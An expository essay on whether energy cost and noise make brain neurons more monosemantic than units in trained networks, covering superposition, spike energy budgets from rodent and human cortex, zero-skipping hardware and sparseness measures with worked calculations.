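# Metabolic cost, noise and sparse firing in brains and in trained neural networks

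## The question and the terms it needs

Brains and artificial neural networks both carry information in the joint activity of many simple elements. In a brain these are neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and in an artificial network they are units, each holding a number that a computer calculates from other numbers. Researchers who study either system want to know how much a single element reveals on its own. Each element might stand for one recognisable thing, such as a particular face or language, or it might take part in many unrelated patterns, so that only patterns across many elements have a clear meaning. In neuroscience this is the old dispute between the single-neuron doctrine and population coding. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) connects it with newer work on what the units of trained networks respond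 to.

Two differences between brains and networks might bear on the answer. A neuron spends energy on every pulse, while a computer uses about the same energy for a unit whatever number it holds. A neuron's response to the same stimulus also varies, while a unit in ordinary use gives the same number each time the same input arrives. If noise and the need to save energy both favor a tidy code, single neurons should stand for one thing more often than single units do. That inference has several steps, and some of them seem sound only while the terms are vague.

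### Neurons, spikes, units and activations

A neuron at rest keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane, with sodium ions mostly outside the cell and potassium ions mostly inside. Input from other neurons pushes this voltage up or down. When the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in and potassium rushes out. This produces a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions through which the cell influences other neurons. Molecular pumps then move the ions back, powered by ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel.

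A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so it signals how strongly it responds mainly through its firing rate, the number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Some neurons also convey information through the exact timing of their spikes, but the argument about cost and meaning is almost entirely about rates. A rate cannot fall below zero, a limit theorists call nonnegativity.

A trained network processes its input in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a simple function to the sum. A standard choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones alone:

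activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −3, no bias, and inputs 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the ReLU gives 0. With inputs 8 and 1, the sum is 4 − 3 = 1, and the unit outputs 1. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well. Machine-learning papers usually call units "neurons" too, which can be confusing when comparing networks with brains.

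A ReLU activation resembles a firing rate in that neither can be negative. The ReLU also gives a reason to study single units. In a purely linear layer, one could apply any invertible transformation to the activations and undo it in the next set of weights. The network would behave identically, although its individual units would look completely different. A function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer with such a function has a privileged basis. They argue that this encourages single units to line up with single properties of the input but does not guarantee it.

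### Features, and responding to one or to several

Those properties are features. In text, for example, a feature might be that a passage is in French or that it mentions a dog. The term is hard to define precisely, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat" does, although it looks like a mixture of two features. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any that a network might learn before people understand them, such as an unknown chemical regularity in proteins. With reservations, they settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, and they admit that this is slightly circular. For this argument, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that a brain or a network represents.

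A neuron or unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known monosemantic example is the "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain, which responded to pictures of the actress and to her written name (*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a polysemantic unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Neuroscientists use the related term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of several task variables.

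Whether a cell or unit counts as monosemantic or polysemantic depends on the categories used and the inputs tested. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the relevant category is mammals and polysemantic if it is species. Similarly, a neuron that fires for one face out of a hundred photographs might also fire for a melody the experimenter never played. So the claim that neurons are more monosemantic than units is only meaningful if both are tested with comparable inputs and equally fine categories.

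### Superposition

The leading explanation for why networks develop polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. A direction here is a pattern of activations across the units. With two units, every pattern is a point on a plane, and a feature's direction is the arrow along which the point moves as the feature gets stronger.

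Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an example with three features on two units. The features, A, B and C, have arrows at 120 degrees to one another. Reading a feature back means measuring how far the activation pattern extends along that feature's arrow, then applying a ReLU to the result. The two units themselves have no ReLU in this example, so their activations can be negative. The table gives the arithmetic for features of strength 1.

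| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Read back as A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the reading is perfect. The overlap produces false signals for the two absent features, but the ReLU removes them because they are negative (−0.5 each). When A and B occur together, each comes out at half its true strength. When all three occur together, the arrows cancel and the pattern is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading could tell the two inputs apart.

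Superposition therefore helps only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each of the three features occurs independently on one input in a hundred. Then about 3 inputs in 100 contain at least one of them, but only about 3 in 10,000 contain two or more. The network can represent a third feature with only two units, and it makes errors on roughly one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any feature. This tradeoff is good because of feature sparsity, the rarity of features in the world. Elhage and colleagues found that small trained networks do use superposition when features are sparse.

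Unit 1 in the table responds to A, B and C, and unit 2 responds to B and C. If each unit responded to at most one feature, two units could represent at most two features. So a network that represents more features than it has units must have some polysemantic units.

Polysemantic units do not imply superposition. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single method of reading recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. If feature A is on unit 1 and feature B is on unit 2, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes A drive both units to 0.71, while B drives one to 0.71 and the other to −0.71. Each unit now responds to both features and looks polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere. Rotating back restores the original code exactly.

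Chance can also produce polysemantic units. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) argue that a unit can end up with several features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own, because the random weights at the start of training can favour the same unit for more than one feature, and training may then leave this arrangement in place. A unit may also look polysemantic when it tracks a single feature for which the observer has no concept, so that its inputs only seem unrelated.

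The cause of polysemanticity matters for the comparison with brains. Any pressure that favours aligning features with individual units, such as a penalty on energy use, could in principle remove polysemanticity that comes from rotation or accident. But if there are too few units, some must carry several features, and neither rotation nor such a pressure can change that.

### The argument in four premises

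With the terms in place, the case for tidier neurons runs as follows.

1. Spikes are expensive and activations are not.
2. The expense makes firing sparse.
3. Economical firing gives each neuron one meaning.
4. Noise pushes the same way.

The conclusion is that neurons in brains should be more monosemantic than units in trained networks.

*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) gives the usual biological argument that a code which keeps most cells silent inherently uses less energy, because a spike takes a disproportionate share of a neuron's energy budget. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) notes that ordinary processors have no energy expenditure analogous to that of neural tissue. A designer can, however, add a substitute penalty when training a network.

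The need to save energy doesn't necessarily lead to sparse firing, where few neurons are active at any moment, because a brain could also save energy by running every neuron at a low rate.

The argument depends mainly on the step from economical firing to neurons that each represent one variable. Roughly, the idea is that a neuron that mixes two variables needs a higher resting rate to keep its firing rate from going below zero, and a higher resting rate uses more spikes. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a version of this for simple linear codes.

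Noise may favour keeping features well apart, because overlapping directions leave small false signals that the readout must filter out, and unreliable neurons add further errors. It may equally favour spreading each feature over many neurons so that the errors average out, but that does not determine how many features each neuron serves.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) is the clearest recent argument for this general direction. Whittington and Dorrell argue that a few biological details, chiefly nonnegative firing and limited energy, explain much of what single neurons respond to. They base the argument on symmetries, which are changes to individual neurons that leave the computation of the whole population intact. Rotation and scaling are both symmetries. In scaling, for example, halving every firing rate and doubling the outgoing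 connections sends the next layer the same signal. In their account, an energy budget rules out scaling, nonnegativity rules out rotation, and together the two constraints favour a code with one variable per neuron. The same constraints also make artificial networks easier to interpret, so Whittington and Dorrell suggest that "the brain is a more interpretable neural network than often thought".

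That is weaker than the conclusion above. It compares the brain with its reputation, not with any particular trained network, and it does not use noise. A network with ReLU units already satisfies nonnegativity, so on this reasoning the remaining difference would have to come from energy. Whittington and Dorrell also call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their examples come from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, where researchers have a fair idea of what the neurons compute, and they concede that vision is much harder.

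The main reason for doubt is that sparse codes with one meaning per neuron and codes with mixed neurons can have the same metabolic cost, depending partly on how that cost is measured. Suppose the measure is the sum of squared activations. In the earlier example of the rotated pair of features, feature A contributes 1² = 1 before the rotation and 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1 after it. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that rotation doesn't change the sum of squared activity, so the preference for single-variable neurons has to come from requiring activity to be nonnegative. They add that even with this requirement, such neurons emerge only if the variables combine freely enough that a plot of one against the other roughly fills a square.

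The other part of the problem remains however cost is measured. If each feature must drive two neurons because one alone is too unreliable, 100 neurons can represent 50 features using private pairs, and every neuron is monosemantic. If pairs can share neurons, the same 100 could represent 4,950 features, one for each possible pair, with each neuron taking part in 99 of them. In both codes a single feature makes 2 of the 100 neurons fire, so the codes are equally sparse and use the same number of spikes. The shared code is ambiguous when two features occur together, because the four active neurons could equally well signal two other features. But rare features seldom occur together, and an energy cost that depends only on spikes gives no reason to prefer private pairs.

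## What activity costs: spikes in the brain, activations in a network

The first premise of the argument is that spikes use a lot of energy and activations do not. Physiologists have calculated how many ATP molecules a spike uses, and their figures also matter for the later premises. Keeping a neuron quiet saves a brain energy only to the extent that its energy use rises with firing, and a good part of that use does not depend on firing.

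### From sodium ions to ATP

During a spike, ions run down gradients that the cell's pumps built up beforehand, so the spike itself uses no ATP. The cell uses ATP afterwards, when the pumps restore the gradients. According to *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle governing neuronal biophysics*, the pumps use one ATP molecule to expel three sodium ions and bring in two potassium ions. The number of ATP molecules needed to recover from a spike is therefore the number of sodium ions that entered divided by three.

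That count has a physical minimum. A cell membrane stores charge like a capacitor, at about one microfarad per square centimetre. Raising its voltage by 98 millivolts, the height of a spike in the squid's giant axon (its output fibre), takes 98 nanocoulombs per square centimetre. That is about 6 × 10¹¹ sodium ions, which take about 2 × 10¹¹ ATP molecules to pump back out. Real spikes use more, because the potassium channels start to open before the sodium channels have closed. Potassium leaving the cell cancels part of the sodium coming in, so more sodium has to enter to reach the same peak voltage.

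Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010) measured this waste in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* by simulating spikes in seven kinds of neuron. In their squid axon at 6.3 °C, 1,098 nanocoulombs of sodium entered per square centimetre, eleven times the minimum. A relay neuron from the mouse thalamus took in 65, which is the minimum for its smaller spike. The height of a spike was only a rough guide to its energy use and the width was almost no guide, while the overlap between the sodium and potassium currents explained nearly all the variation. Some mammalian spikes were less efficient than the relay neuron's. A fast-spiking inhibitory neuron from mouse cortex needed about 2.4 times its minimum.

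### The budget for grey matter

Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) is the source of the standard energy budget for grey matter, the brain tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They added up the ion flows in rodent cortex, assuming that the average neuron fires at 4 Hz. Spikes accounted for 47% of the energy used for signalling. Another 34% went to the receiving side of synapses, where the released transmitter opens channels that let sodium into the next cell. Keeping cells at their resting voltage used 13%. The remaining 6% went to recycling glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, and to the calcium flows that trigger its release.

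Attwell and Laughlin's large share for spikes depended on an estimate from the squid giant axon. They calculated the minimum sodium entry for a spike in a rodent neuron and multiplied it by four, the ratio of actual to minimum entry that the physiologist Alan Hodgkin had estimated for the squid axon. This gave 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP molecules per spike. They supported the figure with separate calculations based on the shapes and currents of particular cells, in a passage reproduced by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Those calculations gave 3.3 × 10⁸ for a cortical pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type, and 5.4 × 10⁸ for a hippocampal one.

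Direct measurements did not support this. In cortical pyramidal cells, the sodium entering during a spike is only 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used that ratio in the 2001 calculation and changed nothing else of importance. The table gives the shares from both versions, along with amounts calculated by multiplying each share by its version's total, in micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute.

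| Use of signalling energy at 4 Hz | 2001 share | 2001 amount | 2012 share | 2012 amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 14.1 | 21% | 4.3 |
| Receptors on the receiving cell | 34% | 10.2 | 50% | 10.2 |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 3.9 | 20% | 4.1 |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 6% | 1.8 | 9% | 1.8 |
| Total | 100% | 30 | 100% | 20.4 |

Only the first row changed much. Synapses moved from second place to first because spikes now use less energy, while synapses use the same amount as before. If a rodent cortex could still use the original 30 units, it could fire at about 6.4 Hz instead of 4, since each additional spike per second now takes 4.1 units instead of 6.5.

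Later reviews mostly accept the revision. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*, compare the two energy budgets and also conclude that synaptic transmission is the largest consumer. More recent reviews divide the total differently. Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, assign 70 to 80% of the brain's energy to resting voltages and the cycling of vesicles, the small packets in which a synapse stores transmitter. Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABA_A receptors*, put 80% at synapses, most of them excitatory. These figures are hard to reconcile and may not count the same things. The reviews agree that spikes themselves use a minority of the brain's energy, contrary to the common claim that they use most of it.

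### What one spike costs in full

The budgets above are per gram. Burroni, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, give the revised figures for a single rodent neuron, which they credit to Howarth and colleagues. A spike uses about 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP, and the neuron's signalling budget is 2.22 × 10⁹ ATP per second. At 4 Hz, spikes therefore use about 4.76 × 10⁸ ATP per second, or 21% of the budget.

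Both inputs can be checked against the older figures. Dividing Attwell and Laughlin's 3.84 × 10⁸ by 4 gives the minimum, 0.96 × 10⁸, and multiplying that by 1.24 gives 1.19 × 10⁸. The budget of 20.4 micromoles per gram per minute is about 2.05 × 10¹⁷ molecules per gram per second. Dividing this by 2.22 × 10⁹ gives 92 million neurons per gram, or roughly 92,000 per cubic millimetre, which is a reasonable density for rodent cortex.

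The 21% excludes the energy used at synapses when a spike arrives. Receptors, transmitter release and recycling together take 59% of the budget, nearly all of it because of arriving spikes. Divided among four spikes, that is about 3.3 × 10⁸ ATP each. *Constraints of Metabolic Energy on the Number of Synaptic Connections of Neurons* (Yuan, Huo and colleagues, 2018) puts the energy for one vesicle of transmitter at 1.64 × 10⁵ ATP, including what the receiving cell uses to pump sodium back out. A spike releases a vesicle at about one terminal in four, so it uses an average of 4.1 × 10⁴ ATP per terminal, and 3.3 × 10⁸ ATP corresponds to some 8,000 terminals. In total, a spike in rodent cortex uses about 4.4 × 10⁸ ATP, nearly four times as much as the electrical pulse alone.

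The energy used per spike seems to stay fairly constant as a neuron fires faster. Howarth and colleagues cite recordings from Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, in which the sodium ratio hardly changed at rates up to 300 Hz. They add that synapses may release more or less transmitter per spike at high rates, so the synaptic part is less certain. To a first approximation, energy use grows in proportion to the number of spikes. In a network, the matching measure is the sum of the absolute activations (L1), not the sum of their squares (L2). The rotated pair of features described earlier has the same total as the tidy pair under L2, but a higher total under L1, where feature A adds 1 when it has its own unit and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 when it drives two.

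The large share of energy used at synapses also complicates Whittington and Dorrell's point that an energy budget rules out scaling. Stronger outgoing connections can make up for a lower firing rate, but a connection twice as strong lets in about twice as much sodium per spike. The energy used by receptors, half of all signalling energy, would then stay the same. In the revised budget, halving the firing rate while doubling connection strength would save about 15% of signalling energy, from other processes tied to spikes, rather than the 40% expected if synapses kept their strength. Low rates with strong connections still use less energy, but the saving is smaller than a count of spikes suggests.

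### How many neurons human cortex can keep active

A spike uses more energy in human neurons than in rodent neurons. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled Attwell and Laughlin's rodent figures to human cortex, where axons and dendrites (the branches that receive input) are about 2.5 times as long and an average neuron makes about 17,500 synapses. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules in total, 3.3 times the rodent figure at the time. Just over half of this energy is used for currents in the receiving cells, and a third is used to carry the pulse along the axon.

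Lennie then estimated how many such spikes the cortex's energy supply can support. Brain scans show that human cortex at rest uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, that yields 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute. About half of it runs the ion pumps. Of that half, 1.3 × 10²¹ keeps neurons and their supporting cells, the glia, at their resting voltages, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes. This is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds.

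An average that low rules out widespread activity. Lennie counts 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 Hz, as a strong signal. The energy budget would support a strong signal in 1 neuron in 312 if the rest were silent. By the same calculation, an average of 1.8 Hz across the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

Lennie's 2003 estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. It uses the squid ratio, which Lennie had no reason to doubt at the time. Replacing that ratio with 1.24 lowers the energy per human spike to roughly 1.8 × 10⁹ ATP and raises the average firing rate the energy budget allows to about 0.22 Hz, or 1 neuron in 230 strongly active. The change is modest because synapses use most of the energy here too. The method is a larger source of error. It calculates the energy available for spikes by subtracting one large estimate from another, so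 if resting energy use were 10% lower, the energy left for spikes would be a third higher. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once to lower the energy per spike, the allowed rate rose to 0.94 Hz. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* reaches about 1 Hz by a rougher calculation from a brain power of 10 watts, but it assumes that over half of that power goes to generating spikes, which the revised budget contradicts.

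An active region can support more firing than the average because blood brings it more fuel. Lennie cites scans in which glucose use in visual cortex rose by about 50% when people went from darkness or closed eyes to a rich, flickering image. He calculates that this would support a strong signal in between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons, and thinks the lower fraction more likely. Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that every glucose molecule yields its full 30 ATP. That yield requires oxygen, and Larios and colleagues note that a sudden burst of activity raises glucose use more than oxygen use. Faria-Pereira and Morais report an estimate that ATP production in human visual cortex rose by only 12 to 17% during stimulation. By Lennie's arithmetic, that would support 0.15 to 0.2 extra spikes per second per neuron.

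These estimates range from one spike every six seconds to about one a second, while the rodent budget uses four a second, which is an assumption about typical recordings. The figures come from different species and methods. Burroni and colleagues give a range of means from 1.5 to 4 Hz. Electrodes tend to find the neurons that fire most, and Lennie thinks this bias inflates many estimates from recordings. But all of the calculations imply that a human cortex could not keep most of its neurons firing at high rates at the same time.

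### Costs that remain when a neuron is silent

A neuron that never fires still leaks sodium and still has to pump it out. It also maintains its proteins, membranes and internal skeleton, tasks that physiologists call housekeeping. Howarth and colleagues put housekeeping at a quarter of total energy in rodent cortex, or 6.8 of their units, while warning that estimates reach a half. Adding it to the revised budget gives a simple formula for a rodent cortex whose neurons fire at an average rate of r spikes per second:

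energy = 6.8 + 4.1 + 4.1r

The first term is the energy used for housekeeping, and the second is the energy used to maintain the resting voltage. At 4 Hz the total is 27.3, and a silent cortex would still use 10.9, or 40% of that. Halving the rate from 4 to 2 Hz saves 30%. Lennie's figures for human cortex give a much smaller share that depends on firing.

| | Rodent cortex, revised budget | Human cortex, Lennie's estimate |
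|---|---|---|
| Full cost of one spike | 4.4 × 10⁸ ATP | 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP |
| Resting cost per neuron per second, with glia | 4.4 × 10⁸ ATP | 1.1 × 10⁹ ATP |
| Average firing rate | 4 Hz (assumed) | 0.16 Hz (derived) |
| Share of all energy that rises with firing | about 60% | about 15% |

Going by the first two rows, one spike uses about as much energy as keeping a neuron at rest for one second in rodents, or two seconds in humans. A neuron firing at 50 Hz therefore uses far more energy than its silent neighbours. A population in which most neurons are silent still uses most of its energy to keep its neurons at rest.

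Direct measurements support the view that a large share of the brain's energy use is fixed. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one housekeeping process at a time in slices of young rat brain and recorded how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main components of the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making lipids for 18%, while protein synthesis used little energy. They start from the position that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly on processing information. Signalling in juvenile slices may well differ from signalling in an awake adult, so the exact percentages should not be applied to adult cortex.

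*The restless brain* reports that, in scans of people, a mental task often adds less than 5% to the brain's baseline energy consumption. This small increase doesn't mean that spikes use little energy, because neurons also fire at baseline. The same review mentions estimates that 60 to 80% of the brain's energy supports signalling driven by spikes, though it advises caution about them. A task may mostly change which neurons fire. Larios and colleagues report that total blood flow to the brain stays roughly constant while local flow shifts towards active regions, and that neurons have almost no fuel in reserve. Energy supply therefore limits firing, even though the brain's total consumption changes little during a task.

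The share of energy used regardless of firing also varies by region. In the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues attribute 54% of signalling energy to maintaining resting voltages, mainly because its tiny and very numerous granule cells have long, thin axons. Doubling the firing rate of the Purkinje cells from 50 to 100 Hz would raise the region's signalling energy by only 8%. Arguments based on the energy used by spikes are therefore weaker for Purkinje cells than for the cortex.

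Quiet neurons can also use energy through inhibition, the input that keeps them from firing. Standard energy budgets include almost nothing for this, because inhibitory channels mostly pass chloride, which is close to equilibrium across the membrane. Howarth and colleagues estimate that restoring chloride takes less than 1% of the energy needed for an equivalent change in sodium. Menzikov and colleagues dispute this, proposing that some receptors for GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, use ATP directly. They call this a hypothesis and give arguments on both sides, and much of their evidence comes from isolated cells, seizures or oxygen shortage. If they are right, a code that silences most neurons by inhibiting them would save less energy than usually estimated.

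### What a network pays for

In a dense layer, by contrast, every unit receives every input and multiplies it by a weight, so a layer with n inputs and m units needs n × m multiplications, whatever the activations are. Language models contain many blocks that expand a list of, say, 4,096 numbers to 16,384 hidden units and then compress the result back to 4,096. Each step takes 4,096 × 16,384 ≈ 67 million multiplications, so a block needs about 134 million for every token (a word or part of a word). Even if all 16,384 hidden units output zero, a standard program still performs the second step's 67 million multiplications, all of them by zero.

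Training doesn't penalize activity either. A language model's training loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This formula depends only on the predictions, so two networks that predict equally well have the same loss, even if the hidden units are mostly silent in one and active on every input in the other.

Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, but it does not reliably discourage activity as an energy cost would. For example, if a ReLU unit's incoming weights have total length 1 and its outgoing weights have length 4, their squares sum to 1 + 16 = 17. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias while halving the outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Both lengths are then 2, so the penalty falls to 8, even though the unit's activations have doubled.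 In general, weight decay balances the weights on either side of a unit, regardless of how often the unit is active. Many units in trained networks are silent on most inputs, but not because of a penalty on activity.

### Skipping the zeros

Even so, the energy a chip uses depends partly on the values of the activations. Digital circuits use much of their energy when bits change, so a chip multiplying a long run of zeros draws somewhat less power than one multiplying varied numbers. A kernel, the routine that carries out a matrix multiplication on a chip, can also be written to skip the zeros by storing only the nonzero activations and their positions.

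In the example above, suppose 1% of the hidden units are active on a given token, about 164 of them. The second step then needs 164 × 4,096 ≈ 0.7 million multiplications instead of 67 million. The first step is harder to shorten, because the program has to compute a unit's weighted sum to determine whether the unit is zero. The total falls from 134 million to about 68 million, so even extreme sparsity saves no more than half unless a smaller calculation can predict which units will be inactive. Skipping zeros in the input would also help, but the 4,096 incoming numbers are typically dense because they combine the outputs of all the earlier layers.

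Skipping zeros usually cuts time or energy by a smaller fraction than it cuts multiplications. Graphics processors are fastest on long runs of adjacent numbers, and scattered nonzero values force them to look up positions and fetch weights from many places in memory. The positions also take up space. If a value and its position need two bytes each, the compressed list is smaller only when fewer than half of the units are active. Skipping also requires exact zeros. A ReLU produces them, but many language models use smoother functions that give small nonzero numbers, which leave almost nothing to skip.

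Specialised chips can go further. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* reviews brain-inspired work on dynamic sparsity, in which the zeros depend on the input and the hardware must find them as it runs. It covers neuromorphic sensors, which send a signal only when something changes, and accelerators for deep learning. A chip that detects a zero can leave its multiplier idle for that step, which saves energy, or skip to the next nonzero number, which saves both energy and time.

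On hardware that skips zeros well, a network's energy use begins to resemble a brain's. An active unit requires one multiplication for each outgoing connection, much as a spike uses energy at each synapse, and a silent unit sends nothing onward. But this changes only the energy needed to run the network. Training still doesn't take that energy into account unless a designer adds it to the loss or builds a limit on activity into the layer. If a network is trained in the ordinary way and then moved to such a chip, the energy savings don't affect what its units respond to.

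### Short of spikes, short of width

A hidden unit in the example has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, so on a standard processor it requires 8,192 multiplications per token whether it outputs zero or a large number. Those weights also take up memory. Compute and memory therefore limit a network's width, meaning its number of units, but making its activity sparser saves neither. Superposition, which fits more features into the units available, is a natural response to the limit on width.

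The cortex's energy supply allows only a small share of its neurons to be strongly active together, but neurons also use energy at rest. In the earlier example, private pairs of neurons and pairs that share neurons used the same number of spikes, but their resting energy use differs. Representing 4,950 features takes 100 neurons if pairs can share neurons, and 9,900 if every feature has a private pair. If one feature is present and drives its two neurons at 50 Hz, the spikes use about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ ATP per second in either code, based on rodent estimates. Resting use is also about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ ATP per second for the 100 neurons, but 4.4 × 10¹² for the 9,900. In total, the code with private pairs uses about 50 times as much energy.

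That example exaggerates the gap because it has only one feature present at a time. With several present, the shared code becomes ambiguous long before it uses much energy. An adult brain also can't shed neurons from moment to moment to save energy, so resting energy use affects the brain mainly through evolution and development, which determine the number of neurons. In a brain of a given size, the energy use that can still vary comes mostly from spikes and their synapses, so any energy pressure on the code has to come from them.

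## Sparse firing, and why it is not the same as one meaning per neuron

A brain that saves energy should send few spikes, and neuroscientists call such firing sparse. The term covers two properties, and a code can have both even if none of its neurons has a single meaning.

Population sparseness describes how small a share of neurons is active at one moment. Lifetime sparseness describes how small a share of inputs makes one neuron respond. Neurons fire at graded rates, so counting the active ones means choosing a threshold. The Treves–Rolls measure, named after two neuroscientists, avoids that choice by comparing the average firing rate r with the average of its square:

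a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

Population sparseness averages over all neurons during one input, while lifetime sparseness averages over all inputs for one neuron. Suppose 5 neurons in 100 fire at 20 Hz and the rest are silent. The mean is 1 and the mean square is 20, so a = 1²/20 = 0.05, which is the share of active neurons. If the other 95 neurons fire at 1 Hz instead, a rises to 0.18, although the five neurons still fire 20 times faster than the rest.

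A code is sparse when a is small, but many papers report 1 − a, which is larger for sparser codes. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* does so, and *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* also divides it by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of neurons or inputs, so that the score reaches 1 when a single neuron or a single input accounts for all the firing.

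A code can be sparse across the population but not over each neuron's lifetime, or the reverse. If the same five neurons out of 100 fire for every picture, the population a is 0.05 for each picture, but each of those five neurons has a lifetime a of 1. If all 100 neurons fire together for five pictures out of 100, each neuron has a lifetime a of 0.05, but the population a for those five pictures is 1. These are extreme cases, but *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* also warns that the two measures correlate surprisingly poorly in some coding schemes.

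### Why a cost per spike favours silence

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, worked out how often a neuron should fire if it is to carry as much information as possible for each unit of energy. In the simplest version, a neuron is either active or silent during each brief window of time, and it is active with probability p. A silent window costs 1 unit of energy and an active window costs r units. The information in one window, in bits, is at most

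H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the average energy is (1 − p) + rp. Information alone favours p = 0.5, where a window carries a full bit. To maximise information per unit of energy, one sets the derivative of the ratio to zero, which gives

log((1 − p)/p) × [1 + (r − 1)p] = (r − 1) × [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The terms in p log p cancel. What remains is log p = r log(1 − p), or

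p = (1 − p)^r

The information in an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rarer events carry more. An active window costs r times as much as a silent one, and at the best p it also carries r times as much information. Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry prove in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* that, with any number of signals, a signal with cost E should occur with probability e^(−βE), where β is the one value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two signals costing 1 and r, this reduces to Levy and Baxter's equation.

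| Cost of an active window (r) | Best p | Bits per window | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Suppose a neuron uses a hundred times as much energy when active as when silent. Its most energy-efficient firing rate then carries only a fifth of the maximum bits per time window, but about 2.5 times as many bits per unit of energy as the rate that reaches that maximum.

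Applying this to a brain requires a value for r, which depends on the length of the window. *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities of irregular firing, oscillations and avalanches* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2017) uses a window of 20 milliseconds, roughly the time over which a receiving neuron adds up its inputs. It takes the energy a neuron uses at rest during a window to be 0.005 to 0.1 times the energy of a spike, which makes r between 11 and 201. The best p is then between 0.02 and 0.16, or a firing rate of 1 to 8 Hz. If neurons can also signal through the number of spikes in a window, the range becomes 1 to 10 Hz.

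In the rodent budget from the previous section, one spike uses about as much energy as a second of rest. With 20-millisecond windows, r is therefore about 51, p is about 0.055 and the best rate is 2.8 Hz. Windows of 10 and 50 milliseconds give best rates of 3.3 and 2.1 Hz. All three rates fall within the 1.5 to 4 Hz that Burroni and colleagues give for average firing, which is a respectable result for such a simple theory.

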